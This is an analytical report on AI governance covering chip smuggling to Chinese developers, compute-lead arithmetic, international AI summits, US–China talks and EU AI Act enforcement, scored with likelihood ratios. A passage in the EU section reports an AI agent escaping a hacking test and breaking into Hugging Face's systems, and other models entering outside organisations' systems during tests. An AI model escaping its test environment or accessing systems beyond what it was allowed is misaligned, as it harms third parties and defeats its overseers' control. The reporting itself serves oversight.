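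Other reports suggest how the chips reached the developers. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* summarises claims by six anonymous sources that dealers dismantled Blackwell servers in South-East Asia, got them through customs under false pretences and rebuilt them in China. Nvidia said it had no evidence of this. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, alleged that Moonshot had bought Blackwell servers and used others in Thailand. Minutes of a meeting between Liang and his investors then leaked. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said competitors needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

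### Leakage and dependence

The study is good evidence that restricted chips, or access to them, reached at least one leading Chinese developer and probably four. Mahadik's *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* notes that the study also casts doubt on the idea that China is catching up, since its leading developers still depend on Nvidia. These conclusions are compatible, because developers who could do as well with old or Chinese chips would have had little reason to take legal risks for Blackwell. These developers also seem to want more Blackwell chips. Chen's *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (2026) reports that Moonshot wants more for its next model.

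The small number of chips is bad news for anyone who hopes to prevent such training runs by stopping smuggling. The best estimates for the five runs add up to between 6,600 and 9,250 chips, equivalent to roughly 15,000 to 23,000 H100s. That is about 3% of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. If customs officers had stopped nine-tenths of that traffic, the rest would still have been more than enough for all five. (Research before the final runs takes many more chips, so a crackdown would still have hurt.)

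Rental may be easier to control than smuggling. The November rule requires a licence once Chinese companies can use more than about 360 GB200 chips in one data centre, and every best estimate in the table is above that. If these companies trained their models in rented data centres abroad, they could not repeat the runs there without a licence or a supplier willing to break the rule.

### Chinese chips and copied answers

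Some Chinese developers say they no longer need Nvidia. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on clusters of specialised AI chips, and DePue found no trace of Nvidia in the weights. This is consistent with the claim but doesn't confirm it, because a model's starting values are often lost in training. He found no trace in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash either. But he found patterns from Nvidia's older Hopper chips in the newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun, so those chips are still in wide use.

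Zhipu says it trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Chinese chips, a claim Epoch AI found in one of Zhipu's job advertisements. Epoch's researchers guess that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run finished models but rarely for the main training of large ones. DeepSeek's V4 is consistent with that guess, since the company says it optimised the model for Huawei chips but the weights carry traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Public data on which chips developers use for training is scarce, according to Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, so Epoch's guess could be wrong.

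Distillation complicates the comparison of costs. A developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers, which takes much less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch. The technique itself is not suspicious, and DeepSeek openly used it to pass reasoning skills from one of its R1 models to V3. The Decoder reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all objected to Chinese developers distilling American models without permission, and Deccan Herald quotes an unnamed American official who thinks DeepSeek's Blackwell-trained model probably relied on this. The accusers either compete with DeepSeek or work for a government that restricts it, so their claims need more evidence than they have given.

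If the claims are true, V3's price is a poor guide to the cost of advancing the frontier, because American companies paid for part of the work. Distillation also leaves the copier dependent on the leader, since it cannot supply answers that no existing model can give. This supports the argument that compute still determines who leads. But distillation also makes it harder to confine a capability to a few companies, because selling access to a model gives competitors a cheap way to imitate it.

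### How many months a compute lead is worth

CSIS judged DeepSeek's models of early 2025 to be broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024, a lag of about half a year. A simple calculation shows that the lag could be this short even if American developers had much more hardware.

Suppose that everyone has the same algorithms, and that the leader's training compute and algorithms improve at steady rates. A follower with less compute then reaches the leader's level after

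lag in years = log(compute ratio) / log(annual improvement)

CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI that the compute available for AI grows 4.6-fold a year and that algorithms improve threefold, for a combined gain of 13.8-fold a year. IFP, an American think tank that supports the controls, put the American lead in AI supercomputing at about fivefold in 2025. At that rate of gain, a fivefold lead should leave China a little over seven months behind (log 5 / log 13.8 years).

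The close match with CSIS's estimate is partly luck. A country's total computing power is not what one developer uses for one model, and Liang thought Chinese algorithms were worse in 2024. Newer models may also have changed the gap. But under the formula, a tenfold lead in computing power would equal about ten and a half months of progress, and a hundredfold lead only 21. At this pace, even very strict chip controls would delay China's developers by a year or two at most, a conclusion that holds under most changes to the numbers. Toner hoped to use such a delay for adaptation, but it would be far too short to keep a dangerous capability out of China for good.

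If progress slowed, the same compute lead would last longer. With a threefold improvement each year, a fivefold lead would last almost 18 months.

### Scoring the evidence

V3's low cost alone is hardly evidence for any verdict. All three camps knew that training was getting cheaper, and V3 was close to the trend, so the likelihood ratio is near 1. People who treated its cost as proof that chip controls were pointless had underestimated how fast costs were already falling.

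The later evidence is more informative. Chinese developers with a fraction of America's computing power seem to trail the frontier by months, and several of the best ones still make an effort to get Nvidia's chips. Suppose the probability of seeing both is 0.6 if the conditional verdict is true, 0.4 if the optimistic one is, and 0.25 if the pessimistic one is. The last figure is low because the pessimistic prediction was that developers with little compute would match the frontier cheaply and almost at once. These figures favor the conditional verdict over the pessimistic one by a ratio of 2.4 and over the optimistic one by 1.5, which is weak evidence in both cases.

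A pessimist may say that a lag of a few months is "almost at once" in practice, and that Blackwell chips in Chinese hands are just what pessimists expected. Someone who accepts this might raise the pessimistic probability to 0.5, which cuts the ratio to 1.2. Giving more weight to the continued dependence on Nvidia might instead lower that probability to 0.15, for a ratio of 4. The score is therefore 2.4 for the conditional verdict over the pessimistic one, with a range of 1.2 to 4.

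This factor overlaps with the score of 3 for the chip controls, so the two should not simply be multiplied. China's shortage of chips was the main reason for that score, and it also explains much of the lag and the demand for Blackwell. Since the shortage is already counted, the new evidence might raise the score by a factor of 1.5, for a total of 4.5 instead of 7.2. It adds nothing on political will, because the score of 3 already includes the delay in banning the H800.

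A frontier-level model trained wholly on Chinese chips would be much better evidence. If the chance of one appearing by late 2028 is 0.4 if the pessimistic verdict is right, 0.1 if the conditional verdict is right and 0.05 if the optimistic verdict is right, then seeing one would favour the pessimistic verdict over the conditional by a factor of 4 and over the optimistic by a factor of 8. Not seeing one would favour the conditional verdict over the pessimistic by a factor of only 1.5, since Chinese developers may keep using Nvidia chips just because they can get them.

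The developer's word would not be enough to show that China can lead in AI without Nvidia. Independent testers would have to compare the model with the best American ones, and the developer would have to show which chips it used, because finding no trace of Nvidia chips proves little. The chips' main components would also have to be Chinese, since Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained Taiwanese processors and Korean memory. A model that had learned mainly from an American model's answers would show only that China can follow without Nvidia.

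DeepSeek may be the first to try. The leaked minutes mention an allocation of 16,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, and Liang expressed cautious optimism about training on Huawei hardware. If each chip ran at half the speed of an H100, together they would have about four times the computing power of the cluster that trained V3, and on paper could repeat V3's main training stage in two weeks. If DeepSeek still trains its next large model on Nvidia chips, the obstacle is probably the quality of Huawei's hardware and software, since DeepSeek would already have enough Huawei chips for a run of that size.

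## From the Bletchley summit to Paris, New Delhi and US–China talks

The United States could restrict China's supply of chips without China's consent, but limits on what both countries build would need consent from both. Since 2023, governments have looked for common ground on AI at four large summits and, in 2026, in talks between the American and Chinese presidents.

### What the four summits promised

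At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to keep meeting. The United States and China both signed the declaration. China also took part in the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement there.

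Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish, before the next summit, a safety framework stating how much risk from its models would be intolerable. The only outcome of the four summits that could have stopped a model was each company's further promise not to develop or deploy one if it could not keep the risks below that level.

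The promise to publish a framework is easy to check. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had published theirs by the Paris summit, but Mistral, the leading French developer, and China's Zhipu had not. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check, because each company decides where intolerable risk begins and whether a model has reached it. If a developer never cancels a model, outsiders can't tell whether all its models were safe enough or its threshold was too high. DeepSeek, which released R1 three weeks before the Paris summit, had not signed the commitments.

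At the Paris summit in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain declined. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The British government objected that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. A year later in New Delhi, more than eighty countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration about spreading the benefits of AI.

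| Summit | Who signed | Main promise | Who checks | What the signatories did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Study the risks together and meet again | Nobody | Met again and commissioned a scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish safety frameworks; hold back models with intolerable risks | The companies themselves | Most large American developers published frameworks; some others missed the deadline |
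| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or Britain | Make AI inclusive, open and sustainable | Nobody | The promise is too general to test |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US, Britain and China | Spread access to AI through voluntary schemes | Nobody | The promise is too general to test |

Belfield's forecast of a summit every six to twelve months has held so far. He also hoped that summits would lead to institutions with the power to certify countries, but none of the four summits created one.

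### From catastrophic risk to investment

By the Paris summit, money had become a main topic. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of planned investment in French AI. Leicht blames the change on Britain's loss of control over the agenda. The British government had wanted a permanent series of summits about safety, but as more governments began to care about AI, they stopped accepting this narrow focus, and the French then dropped it altogether.

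The larger number of countries invited probably also mattered. Most of the countries represented in New Delhi have no frontier developer to restrain and have more to gain from access to chips, models and investment. Adding such countries would move the agenda towards adoption even if nobody had changed their mind about the dangers.

International cooperation on safety seems to have survived this period. Attendance at the summits grew, and the United States endorsed the New Delhi text under the same president who had refused the one in Paris. Joint technical work also continued on the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads its large international group of experts, who published a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026.

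The safety institutes, government teams that test models for dangerous capabilities, have survived too. Britain and the United States announced the first two around the time of the Bletchley summit. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the names, and the teams became the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. Writing before the American change, Leicht thought the US government had nearly closed its institute by accident. He doubted that a government so careless with the institute would use it to reach meaningful agreements.

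The record therefore better fits the view that the summits, which had no powers, changed their subject while the technical work continued elsewhere. This is only mildly encouraging for optimists, because Bengio's group summarises evidence without recommending policies, and the institutes have mostly tested models with the developers' consent. Their work could help a government decide what to limit, but it does not impose any limits.

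### Washington and Beijing, May to November 2026

US–China talks on AI began in Beijing in May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed that their governments should discuss the subject, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 24 September, with Xi already in Washington for their next meeting, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is". Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as adding that this was China's position too.

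The next day the White House announced the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two texts, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese version calls the talks an "AI Dialogue". The name hardly matters, but the governments gave different accounts of whether they had agreed on it. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

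Commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz notes that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would tell the other. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later there was still no public account of who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports.

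Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The Korea Times had taken the promised November round of the dialogue to mean this meeting. If so, the two leaders had about an hour to cover AI along with trade, Taiwan, energy and Iran. In September both governments had said that they would establish a channel for notifying each other. But according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, they had agreed only in principle to explore one, and its scope and operation were unclear.

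### Guardrails and the military pledge

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimal guardrails on AI. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions. HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* reports both remarks, crediting Reuters. The next day he told reporters at the White House that the two countries would "do some joint guardrails", without giving details or a date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump's claim of an agreement on guardrails is therefore well established, but the content of those guardrails is unknown and possibly undecided.

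The Chinese account of the meeting comes close to Trump's but does not confirm it. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), relaying Xinhua, reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and to make sure that AI "always remains under human control". Xi's call expresses what China wants, whereas Trump described something both sides had accepted.

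The same difference affects the unwritten pledge on military AI that Bessent reported on 20 November. The published Chinese account mentions human control of AI in general, but not military decisions specifically. Bessent's own wording varied within one interview. Lawder and Chiacu quote him saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and also that no "major military operation" should start without a person involved. Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing a single target.

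Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its adversaries. A meaningful pledge would require careful human judgement, which would sacrifice some of that speed. But Liao also worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on what the machine recommends. An officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds is still "involved", so an army could keep to the letter of the pledge and lose almost no speed. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide what counts as a major action and how much human participation is enough.

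The pledge also partly repeats an earlier one. When Xi and President Joe Biden met in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers more than nuclear weapons, but the earlier one appeared in an official American account of the 2024 meeting.

By contrast, Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. According to Interfax-Ukraine, he added that his government would not allow it, but also said that people had to be careful about some "bad elements". His statements can be reconciled if he objects to rules made by international bodies but not to a private understanding with Xi. That position would fit Leicht's view that the United States is interested only in hard bilateral bargaining, and it would leave little room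 for a treaty that other countries could join.

The American chip rule of November 2026 took effect on the day of the meeting. Beijing had threatened countermeasures two days earlier but left chips out of its account of the talks. In *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the economist Cui Fan told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. If he is right, the United States will keep limiting China's AI through its own laws and will not offer to ease those limits in the talks.

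### Why declarations are weak evidence

A government can sign a declaration whether or not it means to keep it. Suppose that 90% of governments that intend to keep a promise would sign it, and that 80% of those that don't would sign too. A signature then favours sincerity by a factor of

0.9 / 0.8 ≈ 1.13

which is almost nothing. A refusal favours insincerity by 0.2 / 0.1, or 2, which is more but still weak, and many governments refuse only because they dislike the wording. Now suppose the promise requires a government to admit foreign inspectors. Perhaps 30% of the sincere governments would accept and only 3% of the others, so acceptance would favour sincerity by a factor of 10. The scores below are almost entirely about will, because nobody tried to enforce anything.

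Optimists could cite the joint declaration at Bletchley as a case of rivals naming a common danger, but pessimists could also expect rivals to sign a text that required nothing of them. If the probability of the declaration was 0.7 under the optimistic verdict and 0.6 under the pessimistic one, the likelihood ratio is 1.17 in favor of optimism, which is too close to 1 to count as evidence. Someone who thinks pessimists should have been surprised that China and the United States signed the same text might lower the second figure to 0.45, for a ratio of about 1.6. The likelihood ratio for Bletchley therefore ranges from 1, meaning no evidence either way, to 1.6.

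The American and British refusals to sign the Paris summit's statement, by contrast, favour pessimism. The American refusal has the same cause as the other decisions that followed the change of administration in January 2025, so it adds little separate evidence, and I give it a likelihood ratio of about 1.13 for pessimism. The election does not directly explain Britain's refusal. If that refusal, given the American one, had a probability of 0.4 under pessimism and 0.3 under optimism, it adds a factor of 1.33 and brings the total to 1.5. If the probability under optimism was only 0.2, the total is 2.3. If Britain merely followed the United States, its refusal adds nothing and the total stays at 1.13. Britain complained partly that the text was too weak on security, so its refusal is poor evidence that the British government opposed limits.

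The 2026 talks are harder to judge because part of what happened fits each verdict. Pessimists predicted that rivals would sign statements that required no sacrifice, and so far they have. Those who held the conditional view predicted a narrow deal after a crisis. KJZZ notes that Trump announced the guardrails after growing technology outages in the United States had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. But he and Xi had already agreed in May to hold talks, so the outages may not be why the talks began. Optimists expected verifiable limits eventually, and two months without them is only weak evidence against that view.

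Suppose the probability of what has happened so far is 0.5 if the conditional verdict is right, 0.4 if the pessimistic one is, and 0.3 if the optimistic one is. These events are then 1.25 times as likely under the conditional verdict as under the pessimistic one, which is about the smallest difference anyone could reliably judge, and about 1.7 times as likely as under the optimistic one.

The political scientist Kuo Yu-jen would probably object, since he argues in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that Xi's aim in this year's summits was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". If the AI talks serve the same purpose, the pessimistic probability might be 0.6, and the evidence would favour pessimism over the conditional verdict by a factor of 1.2. Someone who gives more weight to Trump's change of position between September and November might lower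 the pessimistic probability to 0.25, which would favour the conditional verdict by a factor of 2. The evidence is weak throughout this range.

### What would settle the point

A commitment would be much stronger evidence if it required one party to give something up and the other party could verify it. The other party cannot verify the military pledge, because from outside, a strike that an officer chose looks the same as one that software chose and an officer approved.

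The incident channel is more promising. If an American or Chinese model broke into computers in the other country, warning the other government would mean admitting an embarrassing failure, and that government could check the warning against its own records of the attack. A prompt and accurate warning would be moderate evidence that the two governments can cooperate on AI, and a series of them would be stronger evidence. If one government discovered a serious attack itself and learned that the other had known for weeks, the channel would be of very little use. Warnings alone would not limit what either country builds, so they would support the conditional verdict more than the optimistic one.

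A cap on training compute that the United States and China let each other inspect would be far stronger evidence for the optimists, but Leicht thinks secrecy stands in the way. He accepts that researchers have made progress on the technical means of verification, but they have not made those means trustworthy enough for governments that suspect each other of spying.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit of large economies on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump's golf resort near Miami. China is expected to attend, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026), but the agenda makes a broad agreement on limits unlikely. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* reports that the American hosts have cut 16 working groups to four tracks and made deregulation the centrepiece, with AI innovation among the other main themes. The hosts have not invited the heads of the International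 Monetary Fund and the World Bank, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026). Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026) cited sources as early as July who said the summit would mainly provide a setting for the two presidents to meet.

Another friendly statement from Miami would barely change any of the scores. A published text that defined a reportable incident and named the officials responsible would be a small step beyond September. The US–China trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and if the two governments quarrel over renewing it, it will become clearer whether either values the AI channel enough to keep it open.

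## How the EU AI Act has been put into effect

Unlike the summit declarations, the EU AI Act gives regulators the power to compel developers to act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their developers. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems. Both optimists and pessimists about AI governance can therefore find support in how the Act has been put into effect.

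### What developers of general-purpose models owe

Most of the Act deals with particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). The duties on developers of these models have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, and give information to companies that build products on the model. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

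Developers of models with "systemic risk" have additional obligations. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) says they must address dangers including chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. They must also report serious incidents and bring in outside experts to test the model.

None of these duties limits how large a model a developer may train. Developers also faced little penalty for ignoring the duties in the first year, because the Commission could not fine them until August 2026.

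### What the threshold catches

A model counts as having systemic risk, unless its developer can show otherwise, if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission of any such model. For a developer as efficient as DeepSeek was with V3, a training run of that size would cost about

$5.576 million × 10²⁵ / (3.3 × 10²⁴) ≈ $17 million

The law is unlikely to miss the most advanced models, because leading developers train them with far more compute than the threshold. GPT-4 passed it in March 2023, and if the largest training runs have grown fourfold a year since then, they now use well over a hundred times the threshold.

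The threshold is more likely to miss efficient models behind the frontier. V3 used only a third of the threshold compute, and DePue's chip estimates suggest that some newer Chinese models are also below it. If each Blackwell chip did the work of 2.4 H100s for two and a half months, MiniMax-M3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, and Kimi K3 took between 1.2 and 1.9 × 10²⁵, which is just above it. However, DePue's ranges are wide enough to put either model on the other side.

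The gap grows as algorithms improve. At the rate RAND reported, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP when the Act entered into force in August 2024 would take about 9 × 10²³ today, far below the threshold.

The Commission can deal with this by designating a model below the threshold. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a panel of outside scientists can vote by simple majority to alert the AI Office to a risky model. The Commission has appointed 60 scientists to the panel. The criteria for designation include the number of weights, the size of the training data and the number of registered users. V3 would have been a plausible candidate because of its size. But somebody has to notice such a model first, probably after its release, and designation cannot withdraw weights that are already public.

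### Who signed the Code of Practice

The duties are broad, so in July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code that explains how to meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and prove compliance in some other way.

Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In September 2026 the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, down from 28 in an April copy. Eight companies had dropped off the list and one had joined. None of the eight, which include Lawise and Virtuo Turing, is a well-known frontier developer.

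Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter and criticized the rest as "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta said Europe was heading down the wrong path and refused to sign any of it. No Chinese developer signed. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Google and Amazon, complained that the code put signatories at a disadvantage, Agence Europe reported in July 2025. Google and Amazon still signed it.

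Signing the code is weak evidence of restraint, because the companies had to meet the underlying duties anyway and the Commission promised signatories less paperwork. The code also can't be credited with the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all existed by February 2025. Showing that the code has changed anything would require finding a test that a signatory would otherwise have skipped, or a release that it would otherwise not have delayed.

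AI companies have complied unevenly with the simplest duty, which is to publish a summary of their training content. A year after the duty began to apply, more than 30 companies had neither published a summary nor joined informal talks with the AI Office about it, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. This is a poor result for a year without fines, because publishing a summary costs little compared with training a model.

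### What the Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The Council approved it on 29 June 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July. The table follows the law firm Cooley's account.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
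| Chatbots must identify themselves; deepfakes need labels | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks in AI content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems used in hiring, education, policing or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
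| Ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |

Lawmakers weakened some duties as well as delaying them. For example, employers no longer have to "ensure" that their staff understand AI. But lawmakers refused the Commission's request to drop a registration duty for companies that judge their own systems not to be high-risk. They also gave the AI Office more power over products that a developer builds on its own model. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) says the Office can now inspect companies and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

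The new ban is already in force, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It limits what companies may sell but has little to do with whether states can govern the most capable models.

### Why lawmakers delayed the high-risk rules

The official reason is that technical standards were late. A company that follows an official European standard counts as complying with the Act, and without one it has to guess what regulators will accept. The European Commission also cited member states' delays in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules. These problems were real. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, before anyone proposed the Omnibus, and they finished their first standard only in October 2026.

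Missing standards don't fully explain the delay to the high-risk rules. The Commission has not asked for standards on general-purpose models, yet the duties on those models took effect on time, with the code of practice as a substitute. Lawmakers chose to wait for standards on high-risk systems instead of relying on a similar code, which would have been harder to write because those systems range from toys to policing tools.

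Industry wanted lawmakers to postpone the AI Act's high-risk obligations. Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, reports that lawmakers rushed the delay through amid concerns from companies and member states that neither businesses nor regulators were ready. A company that dislikes a rule has good reason to say it isn't ready, so it is hard to tell real difficulty from lobbying.

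American pressure is a weaker explanation for the Omnibus. The relief went to high-risk systems, which banks, employers and manufacturers all over Europe use. If American pressure had driven the Omnibus, we would expect the relief to go to general-purpose models, since most of the leading developers are American. The Commission was also willing to anger Washington over other digital laws. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google for breaking competition rules, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price". American threats may still affect how hard the Commission pushes American AI developers.

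Some critics of the Act think the Omnibus barely changed it. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the Act overregulation, calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says that Brussels only gave itself more time.

### From questions to orders

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. In one set, it asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to the companies that had not published training summaries.

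It is unclear whether the requests were binding. Mondaq calls them legally binding, but Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may decline to answer a simple request from the Office about an AI system, as opposed to a model, but risks a fine if its answer is misleading. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said that several Chinese firms had also received binding requests (interview in Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). The Chinese firms' replies may be more informative, since those firms never signed the code.

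In July an OpenAI agent, a model working through a long task by itself, escaped from a test of its hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions. Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

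The Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not tests under real-world conditions. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the exemption applies here. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the European market. If the lawyers are right, the Commission has no authority over the stage at which this year's worst known failures happened, a gap that lawmakers could close.

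On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the developers themselves do not always know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Developers can report only the incidents they notice, which limits what the Commission can learn from the reporting duty.

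The Commission starts with questions, and Virkkunen said formal investigations could follow. Its later options are much stronger. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces the detailed rules, which have been in force since 10 August. To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand access to its weights, its source code and the servers that run it, and can make the developer switch off logs that would show what the inspectors did. In urgent cases, it can act on preliminary evidence of a breach and order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market.

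A developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

The AI Office may not have enough staff to use all its powers. Pisonero Hernández reported before those powers took effect that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Office can hire independent experts for evaluations, but for now it depends heavily on what developers say about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter whose signatories want the EU to be able to verify those claims, such as how much compute a developer used. They also urge the Commission to follow up its requests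 with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. By late November, the Commission had not publicly gone beyond asking questions.

### How much the survival of the model duties counts for

On the optimistic reading, lawmakers reopened the Act when companies, several member states and the US government all wanted less regulation, and still left the duties on frontier developers alone. On the pessimistic reading, the EU waited until days before the rules affecting the most companies' costs were due to apply, then postponed them, and kept rules it had not yet enforced against anyone. Both readings are accurate, so the outcome best fits the conditional verdict, under which duties to disclose and test would survive. The Act never contained a limit on development that lawmakers could have removed.

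Reasonable guesses for the probability of this mixture are 0.5 under the conditional verdict, 0.35 under the optimistic one and 0.25 under the pessimistic one. The mixture is therefore 2 times as likely under the conditional verdict as under the pessimistic one, and 1.4 times as likely under the optimistic verdict as under the pessimistic one. Readers who think pessimists predicted this kind of delay could raise the pessimistic probability to 0.4, which reduces the conditional verdict's ratio to 1.25. Readers more impressed that the model duties survived American hostility could lower that probability to 0.15, which increases the ratio to 3.3. The evidence is weak across nearly all of this range, and it concerns only the will to govern AI. On the capacity to govern it, the ratio is close to 1, because the Commission has not yet ordered a developer to do anything it strongly objected to.

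Such an order would give us much stronger evidence. Suppose the Commission demanded the weights of a leading model for inspection, or told a major developer to withdraw a model from Europe, and the developer obeyed while fighting the order in court. If the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 is 0.4 under the optimistic verdict, 0.2 under the conditional one and 0.05 under the pessimistic one, then seeing it happen would favour the optimistic verdict over the pessimistic one by a factor of 8. If the developer instead kept selling the model in Europe and the Commission let it, that would be equally strong evidence for the pessimistic verdict.

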